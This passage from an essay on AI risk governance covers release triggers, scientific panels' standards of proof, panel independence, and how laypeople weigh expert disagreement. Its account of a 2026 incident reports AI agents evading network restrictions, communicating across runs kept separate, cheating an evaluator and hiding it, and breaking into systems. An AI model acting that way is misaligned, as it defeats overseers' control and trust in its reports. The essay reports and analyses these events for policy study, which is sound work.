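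The person who decides may also be unprepared. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that people approve releases under increasing time pressure, sometimes relying on AI-written documents that look coherent but that no one understands. They suggest requiring the person responsible to explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, and list what they do not understand. They have tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested a real decision-maker. Committing in advance helps because the decision-maker does some of the thinking before the deadline.

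Triggers fail most seriously when a catastrophe comes without warning, because every trigger assumes that something observable will happen while people can still respond. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its risk assessment, the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. A government can partly allow for this by treating the lack of a good test as a trigger. With a 10% weight on the concerned experts, the calculation above already implies this, since the government should delay if no available test catches at least a third of real dangers. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to pay for better tests.

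### The decisions of 2026

On 12 June, after Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been released, the US government used export controls to issue an order against both models. Scribner reports that the order forced Anthropic to take them offline, though Mythos 5 later returned in a limited capacity with new safeguards. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, dates the models' restoration to 1 July. Acting after release assumes that the government can safely wait, because it can still withdraw a model if evidence of danger emerges. That is reasonable for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as long as it causes no irreparable harm before it is withdrawn.

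The order was also easy to undo, which is evidence against the fear that every restriction becomes permanent. The government's power to issue such orders may last longer. Under a voluntary White House framework, companies give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models, and the Lawfare analysis argues that this framework and the orders together amount to a licensing system in practice. Congress has not passed a mandatory national framework, so no law specifies which observations would lead to another order. This leaves the government free to respond to new evidence but gives developers little help in preparing for its response.

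Meanwhile, according to Scribner, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed development because of safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. Such pauses make sense if the problem is a specific fault that engineers can find and fix quickly, but they would do little if developers had no general way to tell whether a model is safe.

Calls for a longer slowdown grew over the summer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the idea in June, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the US government to help set the pace. On 12 September, a few days after a researcher left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling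 with our lives", Amodei published his own plan.

Amodei had two reasons for acting now. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan lets training continue and starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself only to this first step. Limits on the pace of progress would come next, first through coordination among companies in democratic countries and then through agreements with authoritarian governments.

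Amodei assumes that waiting is productive because researchers can learn a great deal from existing models. As in Bostrom's timing model, the case depends on how fast research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Amodei also assumes that competitors can wait together. A company that slows down alone mostly loses its place, and he wants a coordinated slowdown partly because it would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. Companies and countries that are behind have less reason to accept those terms. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, describes the hostile response from China's commerce ministry. Restricting a rival's chips may gain time, but it makes the global agreement in the plan's last step harder to reach. The evaluators are useful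 even if the later steps fail, since they could improve the tests that any trigger depends on.

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Its supporters have to assume that a warning might come too late, or that no test will be good enough to justify going ahead. The precursor traits are a kind of early trigger and, like other triggers, could catch harmless systems, which is the complaint in Reason's headline.

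In one respect, even a permanent ban keeps more options open than a release, because a later Congress could repeal the ban, while it may be impossible to undo the creation of a superintelligence. This option-value argument is good if the ban works everywhere. If only the United States stopped, a foreign laboratory could still build the system, and Americans would give up the benefits and their influence over its design without escaping the danger.

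## How a scientific body should weigh and report the risk

Every course of action that governments and companies considered in 2026, from a short pause to a permanent ban, depended on a judgement of how strong the evidence of danger was. Ministers usually rely on scientific bodies for that judgement, and two such bodies now report on AI to governments around the world. A scientific body has to decide how sure it must be before it declares a danger. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether it can do this without also judging how bad a mistake would be.

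### Whether scientists must weigh the costs of error

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't do their job without making value judgments. They have to accept or reject hypotheses, and since evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. In his view, this depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. A drug company should be much surer that its product contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than a factory needs to be that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being, before the first nuclear explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a scientific claim inductive risk.

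Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, without having to accept or reject it, and let whoever makes the decision combine that probability with the costs. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions, so no single standard of proof suits them all. In the worked example, the government's action threshold was 2% and the company's was 50%. Both could use a report that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but a panel that had to announce either "safe" or "dangerous" would mislead one of them.

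Rudner had expected this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 10%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about that degree.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas raised the more practical objection that scientists make judgements of this kind long before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about which growths were malignant. Calling a borderline growth malignant risks needless regulation, while calling it benign risks leaving people exposed to a poison. The probability that eventually reaches the government depends on many such choices.

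AI evaluators face similar choices. Someone who reads the log of an AI agent's actions may have to decide whether the agent broke a rule knowingly or misunderstood it. If she records every doubtful case as a misunderstanding, the final count of knowing violations will look reassuringly low. In Douglas's view, her values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but they must not take the place of evidence.

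Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) defends a version of Jeffrey's position. When scientists are unsure, they can hedge, which means weakening a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. The pathologist can record a growth as borderline, and the analyst can give a range of cancer rates. A sufficiently hedged claim is as secure as the facts everyone takes for granted, so scientists can publish it without weighing the consequences of error.

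Hedging works well for the main findings about AI. A panel can be practically certain that credible forecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from about 0.1% to 25%, and that no available evidence has settled the disagreement. But scientists can also hedge a claim until it is useless, as in "the probability lies between zero and one." To decide how far to hedge and which possibilities to mention, a panel needs some idea of what its readers stand to lose. It also cannot hedge every one of the thousands of small choices beneath its findings, but it can at least publish the rule it used for borderline cases and check whether a different rule would change its conclusion.

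### What a panel's silence means

If a panel warns the government only when it is 95% sure that proceeding would cause a catastrophe, it can mislead the government without saying anything false. In the worked example, the government should delay whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 2%, but the panel would stay silent until the probability reached 95%. A government that took this silence to mean that proceeding was safe would proceed. If the concerned experts' estimate of 25% were right, the government's expected loss would be 115 units higher than if it had delayed. At 94%, it would be 460 units higher.

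The two figures imply very different views of how bad each kind of error is. Waiting for 95% makes sense if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger, because 0.95/0.05 is 19. In the worked example, a needless delay wastes 10 units, while failing to delay when a catastrophe would otherwise happen loses 490 units on average, so a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

Ordinary research also tolerates missed effects more than false findings. By convention, researchers in many fields design a study to have a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. (The 5% does not make a positive result 95% certain, since that also depends on how likely the effect was beforehand.) This convention works when a false finding wastes other people's work and a missed effect can wait for the next study, but it is poorly suited to irreversible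 dangers.

Suppose the government again starts with a 10% weight on the concerned experts and uses the safety test from the discussion of option value, which catches 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. One alarm raises that weight to 47% and the chance of catastrophe to about 12%, six times the action threshold. But a panel that waited until it was 95% sure the concerned experts were right would need three independent alarms in a row.

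The panel can avoid this mistake without lowering its standard for calling something a fact. Only good evidence against a danger is a reason to proceed, so the panel has to make clear whether it found such evidence, looked and found nothing either way, or did not look.

### Evidence that arrives too late

The older of the two bodies produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), published in February. Countries at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how well safeguards work, and makes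 no policy recommendations.

The International AI Safety Report also describes the evidence dilemma, in which acting early means acting on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. The dilemma arises partly because studies take months or years and new models replace old ones before then, and partly because developers control much of the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a newer United Nations body, points out that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Assurance about safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill, whereas medicines and aircraft must pass independent checks.

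The UN panel describes the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to reduce it. Evaluators can keep building harder tests, study what happens inside models, and track systems after release through incident reports and anonymised usage records. All three would bring evidence sooner, but few outsiders have the money or access that the harder tests and internal studies need.

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members for three years. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Bengio co-chairs this body too, with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, so if the two bodies agree, their opinions are not wholly independent.

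### A sentence that everyone can sign

The panel is mandated to document scientific consensus and disagreement, and to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its preliminary report appeared in July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. The summary warns that the gap between rapidly improving AI capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It mentions novices using AI to attack computer systems or misuse biology, and the lack of reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

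The members approved the text by "broad consensus", meaning that each agreed with it overall but did not have to endorse every point. This is a sensible way for 40 people to finish a document in three months, but it tends to produce sentences that members interpret differently. If half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and half at 25%, all 40 could sign the statement that AI "may" lead to catastrophe. That statement would not help the government in the worked example choose what to do, because the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

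The panel handles economic growth better elsewhere in the same document. It reports published forecasts ranging from AI raising productivity by less than 1% over ten years to output rising about tenfold in one scenario of full automation. It also cites a survey in which the median economist expected productivity growth of 1.2% a year by 2030, or about 2% if AI progresses rapidly. The panel notes that the economists disagreed mostly about what would happen within each scenario, not about which scenario was likelier. The surveys of catastrophic risk described earlier are less reliable than these forecasts, but a panel could present them in the same way, with warnings.

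Vague wording also becomes stronger as others repeat it. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reported that there are no guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel's own summary makes a narrower claim, that there is no guarantee AI agents will obey their instructions. Both statements would be true whether the probability of the danger were one in a million or one in two.

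### One incident and what might follow

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more careful in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the panel's summary on the UN's website, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

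The panel kept these findings apart from its discussion of what more capable agents might do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release, explains that the panel's brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Without that explanation, governments could mistake the lack of a forecast for reassurance. The brief makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that decision-makers could consider.

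The press release is less restrained than this in places. Its "default interpretation" of the incident is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, which is a modest conclusion. But a few sentences later it says the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling", a much larger claim than one incident can support, even with the wider research that the panel cites.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the brief's whole approach. They argue that harmful shortcuts were to be expected because the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. In their view, the failure was OpenAI's, and the panel shifted the blame to a machine by describing it as a loss of control. They also object that the panel says words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but then describes agents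 as having "willingly" taken a risk for the benefit of the group.

Their complaint about language illustrates Douglas's point. Describing the behaviour in a log as cheating or as a predictable shortcut is a judgement that affects how alarming the evidence looks. The panel could print extracts from the logs beside its descriptions so that readers can judge for themselves.

Tucker and colleagues also quote the brief as saying that some experts consider extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate of its likelihood exists. Tucker and colleagues think governments can avoid this dispute, because a company's liability for its misbehaviour is already a good enough reason to act. That is true of a break-in that has already happened, which a court can punish without any view about extinction. But liability works poorly for losses greater than a company is worth,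 as the brief itself points out, and it doesn't settle whether the government should let the next system go ahead. It is honest to report that no reliable estimate exists, but a minister making that decision also needs to know how far apart the experts are and why.

### Interests and independence

A panel's judgements about borderline evidence are only as trustworthy as the people who make them, so it matters who pays the members and who else employs them. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found no declarations of the members' interests in the July report. The report lists the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry, but it does not give the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues add that none of this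 is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

Some other scientific bodies disclose more. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

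Some of the difficulty comes from how the UN's AI panel was created. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would make its rules. In the IPCC, a plenary of all the member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The drawback of that arrangement is that governments also approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while the UN panel's findings need no such approval.

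The criticism became more specific in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel has some protection, because its members have formally promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. But the members' promise doesn't cover shareholdings, or a salary from a company whose products are under review.

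One panel member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at the AI company Google DeepMind. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes her saying at a UN event that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She may well be right, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build their systems. But readers should be able to see her employer alongside her opinion, and they should also know when a member who gives alarming estimates is funded by a foundation that exists to reduce AI risk.

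The critics' own article is a good model of disclosure. A note at the end discloses that one of its five authors served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and another note discloses that its publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take both facts into account and still find the argument convincing.

Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to say whose evidence it used. The July report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, yet many of its figures for AI capabilities come from developers or people close to them. Outsiders often have no other source. A panel could mark which findings depend on a developer's unpublished data and check whether its conclusion would hold without those findings.

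### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The UN panel could use the IPCC's existing vocabulary for uncertainty. Since 2010, IPCC guidance has given authors two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. Authors rate their confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how far the experts and studies agree. For likelihood, they use terms with fixed numerical ranges. For example, "very likely" means at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%.

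With two scales, authors can distinguish a low probability that rests on good evidence from one that is little more than a guess. The belief and plausibility that Lohn suggested for AI serve a similar purpose. The scales would need some changes before they suited catastrophic risk, because the likelihood terms are very broad where small differences matter most:

| Chance of catastrophe | Narrowest matching IPCC term | Decision at a 2% threshold |
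|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptical experts) | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | Proceed |
| 1.8% (geometric mean of odds) | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | Proceed |
| 4% | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | Delay |
| 12.6% (arithmetic mean) | Unlikely (0–33%) | Delay |
| 25% (concerned experts) | Unlikely (0–33%) | Delay |

A minister who read that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" would probably proceed, although at a probability of 4% the expected loss is 40 units from proceeding and only 30 from delay. Readers also interpret such words differently. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading sentences from IPCC reports took the likelihood terms to be much less extreme than their official definitions, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. A panel on AI should therefore print numbers, using a scale that extends down to one in a thousand or lower.

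Another problem is that the IPCC normally gives a likelihood only for findings in which it has high confidence. Nobody could have high confidence in an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, so a panel that copied this practice would report low confidence and no number, which is roughly what the UN panel did in September.

The IPCC reports how far seas might rise in an extreme case, even though scientists can't agree on how probable that case is. In 2021 it projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of "deep uncertainty" about how ice sheets behave. An engineer planning a barrier to last a century can use both statements. A scientific body could likewise describe the worst AI outcome that the evidence does not rule out, and how it might happen,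 even if experts can't agree on its probability.

### Whether scientists understate dangers

Earlier climate reports handled the ice sheets less well. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any faster flow of ice into the sea, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to agree on a figure. The text mentioned the omission, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit.

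In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections of several aspects of climate change with what happened. They concluded that scientists had been more likely to understate the changes than to exaggerate them, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they expect an exaggeration to damage their reputation more than an understatement would. Public accusations of alarmism may have made them more careful still.

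This is decent evidence about climate science, though the paper covers a limited number of projections, and some, such as those for average temperature, were fairly accurate. The IPCC has also overstated a risk. In 2007 it said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too soon, and it later withdrew the claim.

It is less clear that the tendency carries over to AI. Forecasters did underestimate how fast AI would progress, but faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. People who are worried about AI are also more likely to study it, which pushes estimates of the danger up. But the most outspoken members of a formal panel have to agree on every sentence with less worried colleagues, so the panel is more likely than they are to understate the danger.

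A panel can err towards reassurance as well as alarm, as happened in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. Residents had felt tremors for months, and a local technician was predicting a large earthquake. Members of a national risk commission met there on 31 March and judged a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule one out. Before the meeting, an official of the civil protection department told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that reasoning about the tremors. On 6 April, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that the reassurance led some victims to stay indoors when they would otherwise have slept outside.

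A court convicted six scientists and the official of manslaughter in 2012. The charge was giving the public incomplete and misleading information, not failing to predict the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence. Nobody had told the residents that a series of tremors can multiply the chance of a large earthquake many times and still leave it small. Some of them might have chosen to sleep outside for a week even at a probability well below 1%, because doing so is a minor hardship.

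In June of the same year, WHO declared an influenza pandemic. Governments bought large stocks of vaccine and antiviral drugs and never used much of them. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. A later study estimated the true number at 150,000 to 575,000, which is comparable to an ordinary year of influenza, although the victims were younger. Critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm, and a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained that WHO's decisions lacked transparency.

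The alarm was accurate by WHO's definition, because its scale measured the spread of the virus and not the severity of the illness, but most people took "pandemic" to mean mass death. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret to protect them from pressure. Journalists then reported that experts who had helped write earlier guidance had received money from drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticised WHO for disclosing so little. By then the suspicion had already damaged WHO's credibility, which is a good reason for the UN panel to publish its members' interests before it issues a warning that leads to large losses for someone.

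Neither body got its basic science badly wrong, but Italian officials reassured people without giving a probability, and WHO alarmed them without saying how severe the threat was. These are two well-known cases, so they cannot show which mistake is more common.

### Demands for evidence

Some people would accept this advice about reporting and still insist that governments should act only on what science has established. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) defends that strict standard, although Cotra is very worried about AI. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they would help a perfectly rational judge. The process is slow, but it produces facts that people with very different starting assumptions can accept. After Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, scientists took about 80 years to reach anything like a consensus.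 Cotra guesses that if governments relaxed the link between science and policy, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to make good rules for AI.

She also thinks these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI. To show how quickly the evidence goes out of date, she describes METR's experiments on whether AI helps programmers. A randomised trial found that tools from early 2025 made experienced developers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat the study with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their normal work without AI.

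Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree in time to justify serious technical standards. A decade ago researchers could only speculate about agents that lie, cheat or work around safeguards, but now they have thousands of public examples. She suggests that rapid AI progress could also speed up consensus. That is possible, but scientists could agree that today's agents cheat and still disagree about whether future agents will cause a catastrophe.

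Stephen Casper and colleagues are more suspicious of calls for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they accept that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s delayed regulation by asking for more evidence. They argue that governments that want evidence-based policy should first adopt rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more to meet them.

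The comparison with tobacco has limits. The tobacco companies' own research had linked smoking to cancer, while AI companies have published some of the most worrying findings about their own models. A bad motive also doesn't make an argument wrong, and some skeptics, such as the academics Narayanan and Kapoor, have a serious case against estimates of extinction risk. A scientific body can better judge a demand for evidence by whether the person making it supports the tests, disclosures and incident reports that would supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, want better reporting of accidents. A company that asks for proof but opposes the inspections that could provide it deserves much less trust.

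Cotra's comparison with courts also suggests how to reconcile the two positions, since courts use more than one standard of evidence. The police need far less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner, because a mistaken search does less harm than a mistaken conviction. Most of the measures that Casper and colleagues want resemble a search. With a 10% weight on the concerned experts, the safety test in the worked example was worth 5.4 units, so a disclosure rule that made such a test possible would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. A government could impose such a rule long before a panel had established any danger.

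The same reasoning addresses Cotra's fear about vaccines. Banning a vaccine does serious harm because it lets a known disease spread, and strong evidence contradicts most of the harms that vaccine opponents allege. A ban is therefore unjustified even when the government acts on modest probabilities. But this depends on honest estimates of the ban's harm and of the strength of the evidence, and a government that wanted to ban vaccines could make up both estimates. Cotra is right to want strict rules for what a scientific body may call established, though Casper and colleagues are also right that a government can sometimes act before the body calls a risk established.

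### What a panel should put in writing

A panel that assesses catastrophic AI risk can avoid most of these failures if each main finding includes five things:

- The standard of proof. If the panel calls a danger established only when it is 95% sure, it should say so, and should explain that an unestablished danger may still be well above a government's threshold for action.
- The evidence for the danger and the evidence against it, separately. Readers should be able to see how much of each comes from developers, and how the panel classified doubtful cases.
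- Minority estimates, with the reasons for them. A single average or an agreed "may" hides disagreements that would change a decision. The panel should decide whose estimates count before it sees them, since one extreme figure can determine the result under some decision rules.
- The plausible worst case, including how it could come about and whether anyone could recover from it, even when the members cannot agree on a probability.
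- The observations that would change the assessment, in either direction, and when they might become available.

For the system in the worked example, the finding could fit in a paragraph. The panel has not established whether the system could cause a catastrophe. Sceptical members put the chance at 0.1%, mainly because the world usually changes slowly, and concerned members put it at 25%, mainly because the spread of humans led to the extinction of other species. The worst case the panel considers plausible is a permanent loss of human control. If the system triggered an alarm that was ten times as likely to go off for a dangerous system as for a safe one, the two estimates should rise to 1% and 77%. The government would still have to choose a rule for acting on that range, but it would know that the panel had not declared the system safe.

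## What an individual should do when the experts disagree

Most people learn about AI risk from newspapers and strangers' opinions, but they still vote, choose careers and give money. A voter mainly needs a sensible opinion of the risk. Someone choosing a job also needs to know how much one person can change. An employee of an AI company who could act alone has to consider that she may be the one who is wrong.

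### A layperson and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who cannot judge a subject directly could still have good reason to trust one of two rival experts over the other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not proof, and warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. Readers can try this test on the essays about AI that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander exchanged. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and Pinker's *Will We All Go Together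 When We Go?* (2026) returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom. A reader can ignore the insults and mark which objections got an answer. But the test is less useful when both sides are careful. In the eight-week adversarial collaboration, both sides understood each other's arguments well and still disagreed.

Counting the experts on each side seems easier, but Goldman shows why it can mislead. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' believing it. Together, their opinions multiply the odds of *H* by

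[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if she would follow the first just as readily when the claim was false. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 10% chance that the concerned experts are right, then hears a warning that is three times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. Her estimate should rise to 25%. A second, independent warning of equal strength would raise it to 50%, but it would stay at 25% if a thousand followers merely repeated the first.

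Many people who worry about AI learned the arguments from the same few writers, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Sceptics share influences too, such as the superforecasters' habit of starting from the historical record. Goldman does not require experts to be completely independent for their agreement to count as evidence. An expert who looks for flaws in a colleague's argument and ends up agreeing still adds some evidence.

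In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about AI. Green (2026) writes in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying. They are well placed to judge that speed because AI has been solving problems in their field. But this doesn't make them experts on whether people will lose control of AI, and their signatures on a shared letter don't count as 42 separate assessments.

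Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, people suspect that even warnings serve companies' interests. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw this statement, made weeks before the company sold shares to the public, as either a communications blunder or fear marketing. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggests that leading companies could use such warnings to win regulation that keeps out new competitors. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

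These motives are plausible, but they can't explain every warning. The mathematicians' *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of them is significantly involved with AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. AI companies also have a reason to play down dangers that might lead a government to stop them.

Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should think when all the experts may be biased. Goldman's formula gives part of the answer. If someone would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should make the listener neither more nor less worried.

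Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. A novice who couldn't predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 could still check a specialist's prediction by being there that day. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction this way, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

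### Who counts as an expert

Credentials help only if the novice knows which ones matter. Goldman distinguishes experts in a strong sense, who know many true answers to a field's main questions, from experts in a weak sense, who know the evidence and what others make of it. People can currently demonstrate only the weak kind of expertise on extinction from AI. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder knows how to train models, but the question also involves computer security, biology, politics and forecasting. The choice of field matters because AI specialists and skilled forecasters give very different estimates.

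Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Hinton estimates the probability at 10% to 20%, but also says that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

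In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. If that holds for AI, a citizen should discount both the alarming and the reassuring estimates.

It is also unclear whether to give more weight to people who have studied the danger for longer. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, rather than 5%. He allows that Yudkowsky's estimate of over 99% could come from monomania or from unusually thorough study. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

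*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople can reliably reach better justified judgements in this way, but a voter doesn't have to work out which expert is right. In the worked example, a citizen who averages the two groups' estimates must be more than 92% confident in the sceptics to oppose delay because she trusts them. None of Goldman's five kinds of evidence justifies that much confidence. She could still reasonably oppose delay because she doubts that it would make anyone safer.

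### Gowers's reading and Irving's coin flip

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying to form his own view as an outsider. He had worried more about climate change than about AI, but knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him. Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and decided to think harder about the risk.

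He began by asking why he had avoided the subject. He had feared that if he believed there was, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would have to do something about it. Admitting this was useful because a wish to avoid responsibility is a bias.

Gowers then reconsidered his own objections. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he had mainly argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now regards his arguments from that time as "layer-1" objections, the ones that occur to people when they first consider a subject. The second layer is the usual replies, the third is the answers to those replies, and so on. A common reply to his old objection is that a chess program wants nothing in the human sense but still takes its opponent's pieces. Gowers thinks that anyone who dismisses the danger with a first-layer argument should at least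 learn the reply and have an answer to it.

He also read a paper by Tsimerman and Andrew Critch that classifies ways AI might cause extinction, and finished Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, within a day. He feels far too uncertain to argue for any particular probability, and hopes only to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously.

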